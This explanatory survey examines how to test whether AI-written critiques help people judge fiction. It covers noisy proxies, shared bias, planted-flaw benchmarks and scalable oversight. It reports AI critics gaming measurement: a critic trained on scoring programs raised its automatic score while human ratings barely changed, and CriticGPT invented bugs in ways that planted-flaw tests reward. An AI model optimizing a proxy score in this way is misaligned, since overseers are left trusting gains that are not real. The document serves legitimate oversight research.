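# Testing whether critiques help people judge fiction when there is no correct answer

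## What is being tested, and why fiction has no answer key

Critique assistance means giving a person, called the judge, a written critique of a text before they judge it. The critic who writes it is now often a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. With fiction, the judge rates a story or chooses between two, with the help of about a page of comments, for example that the middle chapters repeat each other, that the sister's change of heart has no cause, and that the ending works. The judge decides how much weight to give these comments. Researchers want to know whether this help makes people better at judging fiction, but they have no list of correct verdicts to check against.

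The question matters partly for practical reasons. A 90,000-word novel takes six hours to read at 250 words a minute, so ten opinions on a draft require sixty hours of other people's time, which is more than most drafts get. Editors with a pile of manuscripts also have too little time to read them all.

The rest of the interest comes from AI safety. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a proposal for training AI systems on human judgments of their work, used writing a fantasy novel as one of its examples. Someone would have to read and assess each novel before the system could learn from it, which makes the training signal slow and expensive. The paper proposed a helper system that would summarize the plot, check the grammar, follow the development of the characters and assess the flow of the prose. Each task is easier than writing a novel, so people could train the helper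 first. The proposal left open whether the helper's mistakes would accumulate in the systems people trained with its help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues later tried using written critiques to help people evaluate summaries.

The wider problem, called scalable oversight, is how to supervise models whose abilities may come to exceed those of their supervisors. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied a related case, in which people can still judge a model's output but the model produces it faster than they can read. One of their two test tasks was writing thousand-word short stories. Fiction suits this case well because readers can usually understand a novel but very often lack the time to read it.

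### Three claims about a critique

Someone who says a critique helped may mean that it was true of the text, that it changed the verdict, or that it changed the verdict for the better. One of these can easily hold without the others. For example, a critic might correctly point out that a character's eyes are green in chapter two and brown in chapter nine. The judge, who had preferred this story to a tidier but duller one, now picks the other. The critique was true and changed the verdict, but for the worse. A mistaken critique can also improve a judgment, as when a critic misreads a scene and the judge, rereading it, finds a real weakness that nobody had mentioned.

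Confirming what a critic noticed in a work does not settle whether the work is good. Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men are asked to judge a barrel of wine. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and a key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom. The key confirms that the wine tasted of leather and iron, but not that it was good. Hume adds that if nobody had emptied the barrel, the men's palates would have been just as fine, but they would have found it much harder to convince the bystanders. A reader of fiction is usually in that position.

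Hume also gives a reason why a list of true faults cannot settle a verdict. He thought the Italian poet Ariosto wrote improbable fictions, mixed the comic and the serious bizarrely and kept interrupting his own narrative, but still charmed readers with the force of his expression and the variety of his inventions. A critic could document every one of those faults accurately and leave a judge with a lower opinion of Ariosto than he deserves.

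The claims that a critique is true, that it changes judges' verdicts, and that it improves those verdicts each need different evidence. A tester can check whether the critique is true by rereading the passage, and whether it changes verdicts by comparing those given with and without it. Only improvement matters to the writer, the editor or the overseer of an AI system, and showing it requires a standard for judging some verdicts better than others.

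### The basic experiment

Researchers take a set of stories, usually in pairs, and randomly assign judges to read them with or without a critique. The assignment must be random because judges who choose to consult a critique may be more careful, or less sure of themselves, than those who don't. The researchers then count how often each group's verdicts match the standard. The difference between the two rates is the assistance effect.

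If the assisted group spends ten more minutes on each story, the effect of the critique gets mixed up with the effect of the extra time. With a whole novel, some assisted judges will read the critique and skim the book. That counts as normal use if the test is meant to show whether critiques can save reading time, but if it is meant to show whether they deepen a reading, the study has lost those judges.

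It is hard to choose a standard for testing whether critiques help people judge fiction. Ground truth is an answer known to be correct independently of the judges in the test, like the total of a sum. Fiction has no ground truth, so researchers use a proxy, a measurable outcome that takes its place, such as the verdict of a panel of editors or a book's later ratings or sales.

A proxy can be unreliable or invalid, a distinction that *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) draws using terms from the social sciences. Reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and random error reduces it. Validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, and it is reduced by systematic error, which skews results in the same direction every time. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates reading difficulty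 from sentence length and syllable counts, is perfectly reliable because it gives a novel the same score every time. But *What is Good?* (2026) observes that such formulas capture how complex a text is and miss how good it is.

Researchers commonly validate an automatic judge by showing that its scores correlate with people's, but Chehbouni and colleagues object that the people's scores may themselves be invalid. They cite a review of twenty years of human ratings of machine-written text, which found that researchers often left their criteria undefined and gave raters vague instructions. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that an abstract concept has no directly observable, universally agreed scores to check a measurement against. They advise writing an explicit definition before building the measure. For a story, "good" might be defined as "keeps regular readers of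 crime fiction going to the last page" or as "rewards a second reading", and those definitions will rank some pairs of stories in opposite orders. Theory does not settle the choice of definition either, since the rhetorical tradition prizes clarity and much literary criticism prizes complexity, and *What is Good?* notes that the two conflict.

### Is literary quality one thing?

Which standard makes sense depends on what literary quality is. In *Predicting Literary Quality*, Bizzoni, Lassen and colleagues (2022) describe views ranging from quality as a single underlying value to quality as pure individual taste, and place their own view in between.

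On the single-value view, a story has one quality, which each reader perceives with some error. Bizzoni and colleagues compare this to measuring a table, where the average of many imperfect measurements comes close to the true length. The best evidence for this view is that some works stay admired for centuries. Readers have admired the *Aeneid* since the Roman Empire, and Hume noted that Homer, who pleased Athens and Rome, still pleased Paris and London two thousand years later. If the view is right, a tester should average many verdicts, and a judge who disagrees with the average of enough verdicts is probably wrong.

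Hume gives a classic statement of the case for individual taste before arguing against it. On this view, "all sentiment is right" because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself and so cannot be wrong. Modern data lend the view some support. Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025), in *Are some books better than others?*, analysed 566,121 Goodreads star ratings to see how much of the variation came from the book and how much from the reader. Differences between books accounted for about 3.5% of the variation and differences between readers for about 30%. Among practised reviewers, the share due to books rose to 7.7%. Rosenbusch and Korthals conclude that one can defend even an extreme version of the view that taste is individual.

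The 30% reflects how generous each reader is overall, which cancels out when a judge chooses between two stories, because the judge is equally generous to both. Differences between books make up about 5% of the remaining variation, and about 9% among the practised reviewers. Those shares are still very small, but the sample covered a narrowed range of books, since readers had chosen every one and a publisher had accepted most of them. Hume wrote that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby level with Milton might as well maintain that a molehill is as high as Tenerife, and he thought the equality of tastes plausible only among works of nearly equal merit.

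The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) raises a related objection. A judgment of taste is based on a feeling of pleasure, but people who make one treat it as correct and the opposite judgment as a mistake. Even people who reject this in theory do it in practice with the music they hear and the objects in their homes. The entry also accepts that a comparison between two very different works may have no right answer.

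If taste is wholly individual, critiques can still be tested, but only against each reader's own judgment. A critique helps if it brings a reader's quick verdict closer to the one the same reader would reach after reading slowly and completely. But that slower verdict can also change, because readers can lose faith in their own standards. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes writers who learned that they had preferred AI prose to human prose. Many lost confidence in their criteria and began to value writing for the process and intention behind it rather than the quality of the prose.

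Bizzoni and colleagues take the middle position, which they call mild perspectivism: readers fall into classes, each with its own reasonably stable standard. They examined 57,369 Danish book reviews from 2010 to 2021, in which newspaper critics gave an average of 4.1 points out of 6 and bloggers 4.5. Male reviewers' five highest-rated authors included Melville, Bolaño and Hugo, while female reviewers rated romance, crime and fantasy highly. This evidence is suggestive rather than strong. Reviewers mostly pick their own books, so the data show more clearly that groups read different books than that they disagree about the same ones. Philosophers have also found room for pluralism in Hume, who made the joint verdict of ideal critics the standard of taste. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that this verdict gets its authority from including blameless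 differences among the critics, not from their convergence.

Researchers who accept that there is more than one valid standard for fiction have to specify which readers' standard they are using. A critique of a story's slow pacing might move judges' opinions closer to those of thriller readers and further from those of literary fiction readers. Researchers who pooled the two groups could then find no effect.

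People with different views about taste disagree least over pairs in which one story is much better than the other. Almost everyone will accept that a competent published story is better than a careless first draft. A tester who uses only such pairs gets a fairly safe standard, but tests critiques where judges need them least.

### How a noisy proxy shrinks the effect

Suppose the tester has defined "better", and one story in each pair is better by that definition. A judge picks the better story with probability *a*, and the proxy, perhaps a panel, picks it with probability *q*. Assume the judge and the proxy err independently, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

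The judge can match the proxy in two ways. Both may be right, which has probability *aq*. Or both may be wrong, with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*), and since a pair holds only one worse story, two wrong picks always land on the same one. Therefore

match rate = *aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*) = (1 − *q*) + *a*(2*q* − 1).

The second form shows that each percentage point of real accuracy adds only 2*q* − 1 points to the match rate, or 0.4 points when *q* = 0.70. Judges who are right 65% of the time match the proxy 56% of the time (0.30 + 0.4 × 0.65), and judges who are right 75% of the time match it 60% of the time, so a ten-point gain in real accuracy raises the match rate by only four points.

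| Accuracy of the proxy (*q*) | Match rate of judges who are 65% right | Match rate of judges who are 75% right | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% | 75% | 10 points |
| 90% | 62% | 70% | 8 points |
| 70% | 56% | 60% | 4 points |
| 60% | 53% | 55% | 2 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | none |

If the proxy is right 70% of the time, a perfect judge would match it only 70% of the time. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves this more generally for programs that sort items into classes. When the labels are faulty, the highest possible score equals the labels' accuracy, and the program that reaches it is the one that is truly right. When errors are independent, the proxy therefore hides much of the gain but still ranks the better group of judges higher.

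The dilution means a study needs many more verdicts. With the usual settings (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect), a tester needs about 330 verdicts in each group to detect a rise from 65% to 75%, but about 2,400 to detect the rise from 56% to 60%. A small study that finds no significant effect against a noisy proxy therefore provides very little evidence about the critiques.

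Epidemiologists face the same arithmetic when a test misdiagnoses some patients, and they work back from the test results to the true rate of disease. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard correction, which for a pair of stories gives accuracy as *a* = (match rate + *q* − 1) / (2*q* − 1). The formula fails at *q* = 0.50, where the proxy is no better than chance. It also requires *q*, which epidemiologists estimate by giving some patients both the imperfect test and a trusted one. Fiction has no trusted test, so *q* has to be guessed, and the result is sensitive to the guess. If the match rate rises from 56% to 60%, accuracy has risen from 60% to about 67% if the proxy is right 80% of the time, but from 80% to 100% if the proxy is right only 60% of the time.

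### How shared bias inflates it

All of this depends on errors being independent. Shared bias, an error common to the critic and the proxy, pushes the result the other way. Suppose the proxy is a panel of editors whose preference for ornate prose leads it to pick the worse story in 30 of 100 pairs, and the critic praises the same 30 stories for the same reason. Judges without a critique are right in 75 pairs, and since their errors are unrelated to the panel's, they match it in about 60. Judges with the critique follow it every time, so they match the panel in all 100 pairs and are right in 70. The study therefore reports a 40-point gain, although the critique lowered the judges' accuracy by five points.

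Real cases will be milder, but more data would not reveal the mistake. A larger sample averages out random error, so here it would only give a more precise estimate of a false gain. The PPR Panel, which advises the European Food Safety Authority on pesticides, describes a similar problem in medical research. People who are ill may search their memories harder for a past exposure than healthy people do, and this difference in recall error between the groups can push the apparent effect away from zero.

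The danger is clearest when one language model writes the critiques and another supplies the standard. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with known answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The errors of more accurate models coincided more often. Using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. These were exam questions, so the size of the overlap may be different for fiction. Choosing a critic and a standard from different companies may not reduce the overlap, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which measured shared errors among AI judges on preference data, found judges from different providers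 about as correlated as judges from the same one.

A human panel lowers this risk but doesn't remove it, because developers train language models partly on human ratings. A model may have picked up the tastes of the kind of reader who sits on the panel.

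## Tests in which the answer is known: checkable tasks and planted flaws

Researchers first tested critique assistance on work where someone can check whether a criticism is right, such as summaries, computer code and exam questions. A tester can create one checkable question about a story by damaging the story on purpose. Because the tester knows where this planted flaw is, they can check whether a critic or a judge found it.

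### Summaries and code

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI gave paid labelers a passage, such as a short story or a news article, and a summary of one aspect of it, such as the setting. The labelers wrote every criticism of the summary they could think of. In half the cases they also saw eight criticisms from a language model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. When a model had written the summary, assisted labelers found something to criticize in 78% of cases and unassisted labelers in 54%. The average rating was 4.9 out of 7 with assistance and 5.6 without.

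The critiques changed verdicts, but the lower ratings were not necessarily more accurate, because the model had to produce criticisms even of a perfect summary, and labelers may have accepted bad ones. To find out, Saunders and colleagues had some labelers write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw and record what the flaw was. Other labelers found the recorded flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without. The labelers who planted the flaws also checked the others' criticisms. Assisted labelers made more valid criticisms per summary (0.96 against 0.62), but the share of criticisms judged valid was about the same with assistance (71%) as without (73%).

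These labelers were looking for faults, which is probably easier to help with than choosing the better of two texts. Saunders and colleagues had tried a comparison task first and found it harder to work with. An editor with two manuscripts and room for one has to make that kind of comparison.

Two years later, another OpenAI team applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). The team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code. The contractors also ran an AI critic on the altered program and tried to make sure it missed the bug at least once in three attempts.

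The team had practical reasons for inserting bugs. Style sways raters, who can also struggle to check an obscure claim or notice that a critique has left out something important. Many programs also contain no serious error, so testers learn little from critiques of them. With an inserted bug, raters can start by checking whether the critique caught it. Raters agreed with one another more when they had a description of the bug.

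CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that the team trained to write such critiques, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. But CriticGPT also invented bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than the reviewers did. Critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the real bug but also more likely to include a false one. A test that scores only whether the critic mentioned the planted flaw therefore rewards a critic that complains about everything. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's output before submitting it caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones.

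The inserted bugs were more severe on average than the mistakes ChatGPT makes unprompted, and harder for people to spot. McAleese and colleagues therefore also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that a first rater had marked as flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of those cases they found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison is suggestive, but the assisted contractors saw only answers that the critic had flagged, and a persuasive critique could have led some of them to see a fault that wasn't there.

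### Questions with one right answer

A person with an AI assistant might do well simply by copying it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, therefore compared assisted people's answers with the model's own. Their 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on three of the four, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. Participants first guessed, then questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave a final answer.

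Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it. Anyone who had copied the model's original answers would have scored 75%.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned analysis showed no significant benefit. They did noticeably better than the others when the model was wrong, apparently because they leaned towards its answer less. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

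In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, researching each question online for about 20 minutes. All saw GPT-4's written answer, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Another ten people, who worked without AI, were also right 73% of the time. The list may have been poor help, since experts thought only about 40% of its points would be useful for a layperson to research.

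More worryingly, participants were surer of GPT-4's answer after doing their research than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes. A critique could have the same effect on a judge who reads it before the story. Someone told beforehand that the middle of a novel is slack will easily find slack pages there.

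The information an assistant shows people may matter as much as its accuracy. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from an AI system's replies. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while individual raters judged 75.1% correctly. But people were more accurate than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The researchers gave those sentences to raters and varied how much of the fact-checker's work each group could see.

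Raters who saw its explanation and verdict were 84% to 86% accurate on the sentences it had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. They did worse than raters without help on the sentences it had misjudged. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence reached 79.3% on the first set and did about as well as raters without help on the second (64.0% against 61.5%, a difference within the range of chance). Showing only search results and quoted evidence was the only form of help that raised accuracy overall. Jain and colleagues also showed some raters a case for each verdict, which neither helped nor harmed them, so the evidence for presenting both sides is mixed.

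The researchers then used the fact-checker's verdicts where its confidence was high and the majority vote of evidence-assisted raters elsewhere. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no assistance. In a later round, the raters had more practice, and their unassisted accuracy across all the sentences had risen to 82.7%. Quoted evidence no longer helped them, and the version with explanations, verdicts and confidence scores made them less accurate. Assistance that helps beginners may therefore not help experienced editors, or may even make them less accurate.

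For a story, the equivalent of quoted evidence would be a set of passages without comment. For example, the critic would place two differing descriptions of a character's eyes side by side and let the judge decide whether the change is a mistake and whether it matters.

### Stories with planted damage

The most detailed test of AI critics on damaged fiction is StoryFeedback, a dataset that Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Help Me Write a Story*, built at Google DeepMind. They began with 326 very short English stories from public collections, including fables and stories based on proverbs. They then made three damaged copies of each story:

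- A program translated the story into German and back ten times, which disturbs the grammar, the tone and sometimes the meaning.
- A program swapped two neighbouring sentences, so that events come in the wrong order.
- A program deleted one sentence at random, which can remove something that the reader needs to know.

In one of the stories, a family on holiday in Italy asks a stranger to take a group photograph. The stranger obliges, and it becomes their favourite picture of the trip. After ten rounds of translation, "They obliged" had become "You hesitated". In the swapped version, the picture is the family's favourite before the stranger has agreed to take it.

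With the originals, this gave 1,304 stories. Eight language models then each wrote feedback on every story under four instructions, with and without worked examples, for a total of 83,456 pieces of feedback. All four instructions told the model to reply that the text was perfect as it stood if it found no problem.

People then assessed 1,920 of these pieces, spread evenly over the models, instructions and kinds of damage, with three annotators per piece. The annotators read the story and wrote their own feedback before they saw the model's, which made it harder to skim. They then answered whether following the model's feedback would improve the story, whether it would fix the story's biggest problem and, once they had seen the original, whether it would repair the planted damage. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, so the scores below are average ratings, not percentages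 of flaws found.

| Model | Suggestions would improve the story | Fixes the biggest problem | Repairs the planted damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Bloomz 176B | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Bloomz 7B | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

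All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what a critic can do at the end of 2026. Every model scored higher for making helpful suggestions than for addressing the biggest problem, and this pattern is more likely to last than the scores themselves. A critic can make only correct points and still direct a judge to the wrong part of the story.

The models detected some kinds of damage better than others. Feedback on the translated stories scored 0.58 for repairing the damage, against 0.38 for swapped sentences and 0.37 for deleted ones. Critics may generally find omissions harder to notice than errors. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026), which tested a very different kind of text, GPT-4o detected 89% of planted false statements but 45% of planted omissions. If the same holds for fiction,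 AI critics will be weakest on common editorial complaints, such as a missing motive or a skipped scene.

The wording of the request also affected the scores, in a way that surprised Rashkin and colleagues. Models told to find the one problem in the text scored 0.44 for fixing the biggest problem, while models told to write a bulleted list, with a checklist of possible faults, scored 0.72. A list gives a critic several chances to find the right fault, much as longer critiques caught more bugs in code. But length does not explain everything. On the planted damage, a bulleted list without the checklist scored 0.41, no better than a single sentence of feedback (0.44), and adding the checklist raised the list's score to 0.51. The checklist included bad ordering and missing information, the faults that swapping and deleting sentences produce, so the testers had partly told the models what to look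 for.

Undamaged stories test for the opposite mistake, finding fault where there is little to find. A quarter of the stories were undamaged, so if a model called stories perfect at random, 25% of those calls would be correct. The two Bloomz models did no better. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, at 52%, so nearly half of the stories it called perfect had planted damage. When models criticized undamaged stories, their suggestions were weaker, scoring 0.63 for improving the story and 0.49 for fixing its biggest problem.

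But the original stories also had flaws. When a model called an undamaged story perfect, the annotators agreed with it only a little more than half the time, and they agreed with one another less on this question than on any other. The planted damage was therefore not always a story's worst flaw. A critic that missed a swapped sentence but criticized a pointless ending could have been making the better criticism, yet it would have scored lower for repairing the planted damage.

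### Training a critic on the annotations

Testers can also use such annotations to train a critic. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) used the 1,920 annotated pieces to build three scoring programs. One predicts whether annotators would think feedback addresses the biggest problem, another whether they would think it is specific to the story, and the third whether they would think following it would improve the story. They then trained small language models to write feedback that these programs score highly. Unlike some earlier ways of training critics, this method needs no record of how writers revised their stories.

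The scoring programs were imperfect substitutes for the annotators. Their predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.87 for specificity (1 is perfect agreement), but at only 0.54 for addressing the biggest problem. That quality is the most important one for a judge who is short of time.

Stahl and colleagues then hired five people with experience of writing or editing to rate 600 pieces of feedback from 1 to 5. The trained version of Gemma, a small model, scored 3.69 for overall constructiveness, compared with 3.55 for the untrained version and 3.19 for Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. A version trained only to give suggestions that would improve the story scored highest, at 4.01.

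On the StoryFeedback stories, training raised the automatic score for addressing the biggest problem from 0.67 to 0.93, with smaller gains on two other collections. Human ratings of the same quality, taken over all three collections, barely changed, from 4.23 before training to 4.24 after. The human ratings were already high, which left less room to improve, but most of the apparent progress showed up only in the automatic score that the critic was trained to raise. This is an early symptom of over-optimization, in which training raises a proxy score without improving quality to match, and eventually makes quality worse.

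Nothing in the training tested whether the feedback was true of the story, either. Raters gave only 2.8% of the trained critic's feedback the lowest score for constructiveness, which Stahl and colleagues take as a sign that severe errors were rare. This is weak evidence, because raters may not notice when a confident, specific suggestion rests on a misreading.

### Plot holes

A swapped sentence is a crude sort of flaw. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, planted one closer to what readers complain about, the plot hole. They concentrated on continuity errors, in which a story contradicts something it has already established. Formally, let *F* be the set of statements that are true in the story. A statement *φ* in that set is a continuity error if the remaining statements imply that it is false:

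*F* without *φ* ⇒ not-*φ*.

Few contradictions in fiction are that explicit. If a story puts a man at sea on Monday and at his desk in Vienna on Tuesday, readers need to know roughly how long sea travel takes to see a contradiction. Ahuja and colleagues therefore widened the definition of a plot hole to include contradictions with what a community of readers believes about the world, so two communities can disagree about whether a story has one.

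They planted the errors with the help of language models, in these steps:

1. A model divides the story into three acts and lists facts established in the first.
2. It scores how much each fact matters to the later plot, and the program keeps only facts of middling importance. Contradicting a trivial fact would change nothing, and contradicting a central one would turn the story into nonsense.
3. A model rewrites the whole story as if one of those facts were false.
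4. The program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. A model looks at the altered lines and decides whether they contradict the opening. It does this five times, and the program keeps the story only if the answer is yes at least four times.
6. At least three people check each surviving story, and a majority must accept the error as genuine.

Suppose the opening establishes that a miller's daughter cannot read. The model rewrites the tale so that she has always been able to read. In the joined version, she cannot read in the first act but reads the king's letter in the third, without having learned in between.

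People accepted about 70% of the errors they reviewed, which left 207 flawed stories. The researchers added 207 unaltered ones to make a balanced test of 414 stories, averaging 731 words each. A second set contains 200 fairy tales, averaging 2,703 words each. The basic task is to say whether a story contains a continuity error. A harder version also requires the critic to identify a sentence containing the error and a sentence it contradicts, so that guessing "yes" correctly is not enough to get credit.

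Most of the models found the shorter stories hard, and almost all of them did little better than guessing on the longer ones. Letting a model reason for longer before answering did not reliably help. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025) later quoted accuracies on the shorter stories of around 53% for Qwen2.5-32B and 63% for OpenAI's o3-mini, where guessing gives 50%. Both models came out in 2024 or early 2025, and AI critics have improved a great deal since, so these figures don't show the limit of what AI can find. Gurung and colleagues also trained a model on the stories, rewarding it each time its yes or no was right. They could do this because the flaws were planted, so a program could check each answer without a person's help.

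Length made the task harder here, and a novel is more than thirty times as long as the longer fairy tales. Models also miss many errors in non-fiction. *FLAWS* (2025) presents 713 scientific papers with planted errors. The best models at the time identified at most 39.1% of the errors, even with ten guesses per paper. In *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2026), Lovering, Ebner and colleagues report that the best models they tested missed almost half of the inconsistencies in their collection.

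They also ran a model on 50 real papers. It made 196 suggestions, and the researchers judged 136 of them to be genuine inconsistencies that the papers' authors had missed. If someone had planted one error in each paper and counted every other complaint as a false alarm, most of those complaints would have been wrongly dismissed. A study that plants flaws in stories therefore needs someone to check the critic's other remarks as well, which takes longer and requires rules for what counts as a valid complaint.

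### Planting false criticisms

All of these tests measure whether a critic can find a real flaw. A tester can instead plant a false criticism in the critique and see whether judges accept it.

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, did this with teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and rated each on ten qualities, such as accuracy and pacing, from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI judge's score and reasons for each quality, marked how much they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They kept only changes that a viewer could recognize as wrong from the video, which left 26 planted errors. The AI was too harsh in 17 of them and too generous in 9. The researchers told the raters that the AI could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

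Raters marked clear disagreement with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the AI's sound scores. They caught exaggerated praise somewhat more often than unfair criticism (51% against 40%), though with so few cases the gap may be due to chance. They also caught larger errors more often (55% of four-point errors against 29% of two-point errors).

Missing an error did little damage, since most raters kept their own scores whatever the AI's were. They revised 21% of their ratings on the planted errors and 17% on the sound scores. Only 17% of the revisions on planted errors moved towards the false score. Committing to a score before seeing the AI's probably protected the raters. A judge who reads a critique before the story has no earlier score to keep, so a test of how critiques mislead people should include that order as well.

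The same study shows how hard it is to measure a benefit. Where the researchers had not changed the AI's score, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw it. But every rater rated the videos unassisted first, and no group rated them twice without the AI, so some of the gain could come from a second look. The AI also influenced the reference scores, because the researcher who set them had read its comments. When Dong and colleagues compared the ratings with the raters' unassisted consensus instead, the gain shrank from 0.14 to between 0.05 and 0.10, depending on the calculation. Part of the original gain was therefore probably due to shared bias.

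Testers could easily adapt the planted-criticism design to fiction by adding one claim that the text refutes to a sound critique. For example, the critique might say that the widow never learns who wrote the letters, when she finds out in the last scene. If judges repeat the claim or lower their ratings because of it, they have trusted the critique over the text. The false claim has to concern something a reader can look up, because a tester cannot be sure that a remark such as "the dialogue is wooden" is false.

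### From planted flaws to verdicts

StoryFeedback, its successor and the plot-hole tests all measure the critic's performance. None of them gave critiques to one group of judges and withheld them from another, so they do not show that critiques helped anyone judge a story better. Planting a flaw in a story would make that experiment possible. Each judge would rate either the damaged or the undamaged version, with or without a critique of it, because a judge who saw both could find the damage by comparing them line by line.

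Suppose unassisted judges give the original an average of 5.0 and the damaged copy 4.8, while assisted judges give them 4.5 and 3.9. The critiques have made judges harsher about both versions, as any list of faults might. They have also widened the gap between the versions from 0.2 to 0.6, which is the evidence of better judgment. In Saunders and colleagues' study of summaries, harshness alone could explain the fall in ratings from 5.6 to 4.9, so their count of intended flaws is more informative.

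The experiment depends on the damage making the story worse, and a random deletion often doesn't. If the program had deleted "They obliged" from the holiday story, a reader would still understand that the stranger took the picture. Some stories might even improve with a sentence removed. Pairs in which neither version is better shrink the measured effect, just as a noisy proxy does, so people should check the damage first. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes such a check for planted mistakes in machine-learning experiments. Reviewers choose the sounder of two designs without knowing which is the original, and only then learn what the planted flaw was and decide whether it was fair and serious. The same procedure would work for stories, though some would have to be discarded.

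How testers select flaws also affects how often critics find them. McAleese and colleagues preferred bugs that an AI critic tended to miss, which makes critics look worse than they would on a random sample. Ahuja and colleagues kept only plot holes that a language model could recognize when it saw the altered lines, which may favour the kind that models recognize well. Neither study's detection rate is an estimate of how many of the natural flaws in a manuscript a critic would find.

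The texts are also unlike manuscripts. Stahl and colleagues put the average StoryFeedback story at 62 words, which takes about 15 seconds to read. GPT-4's feedback averaged 349 characters, roughly the length of the story, so a judge wouldn't save time by reading the critique. The planted damage can be repaired by moving or restoring a sentence. An editor's main objections to a novel, such as a slow middle or a narrator who grows tiresome, are spread over hundreds of pages and can't be planted with a single edit. Stahl and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked worse against other critics on the original stories than on the damaged ones, which suggests that skill with planted damage doesn't fully carry over to the faults writers produce themselves.

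Longer stories and subtler damage would reduce these problems but leave another. A damaged story and its original have the same characters, the same setting and mostly the same sentences. They are otherwise equally good, so a judge only has to find the flaw to know which is better. An editor choosing between two different stories may have to weigh a plot hole in one against dull prose in the other, and the plot hole may hardly matter. Ahuja and colleagues cite the literary scholar Marie-Laure Ryan, who distinguishes plot holes that damage the plot from harmless ones that serve a symbolic purpose, but they count both as errors in their test. A critic that reports every plot hole would do well on the test but could still lead a judge to reject the better story.

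Testers can catch the worst cases of a critique leading judges to give a flaw too much weight by using pairs of very unequal quality. They would plant a small continuity error in an accomplished story, pair it with a clumsy but consistent one, and have the critic point out the error. Hardly anyone would dispute that judges who switch to the clumsy story have given the error too much weight. When both stories are good, a planted flaw doesn't show which is better, so testers have to use other readers' judgments as the standard.

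## Expert panels as the standard

The obvious choice for a panel is people who judge fiction professionally, such as editors, critics, published writers or teachers of writing. They judge the stories, and the tester combines their verdicts into a standard. A separate group of judges takes part in the critique experiment, and the tester compares their verdicts with that standard.

### From separate readings to one verdict

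Researchers have not agreed on who qualifies as an expert. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in *A Scattered CAT*, reviewed studies of creative work and found that they used experts with eight years in product design, four or five years of studio art, or three years of engineering coursework. Researchers who study fiction mostly recruit by credential, such as a novel from an established publisher, a teaching post, or a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the standard American degree in creative writing.

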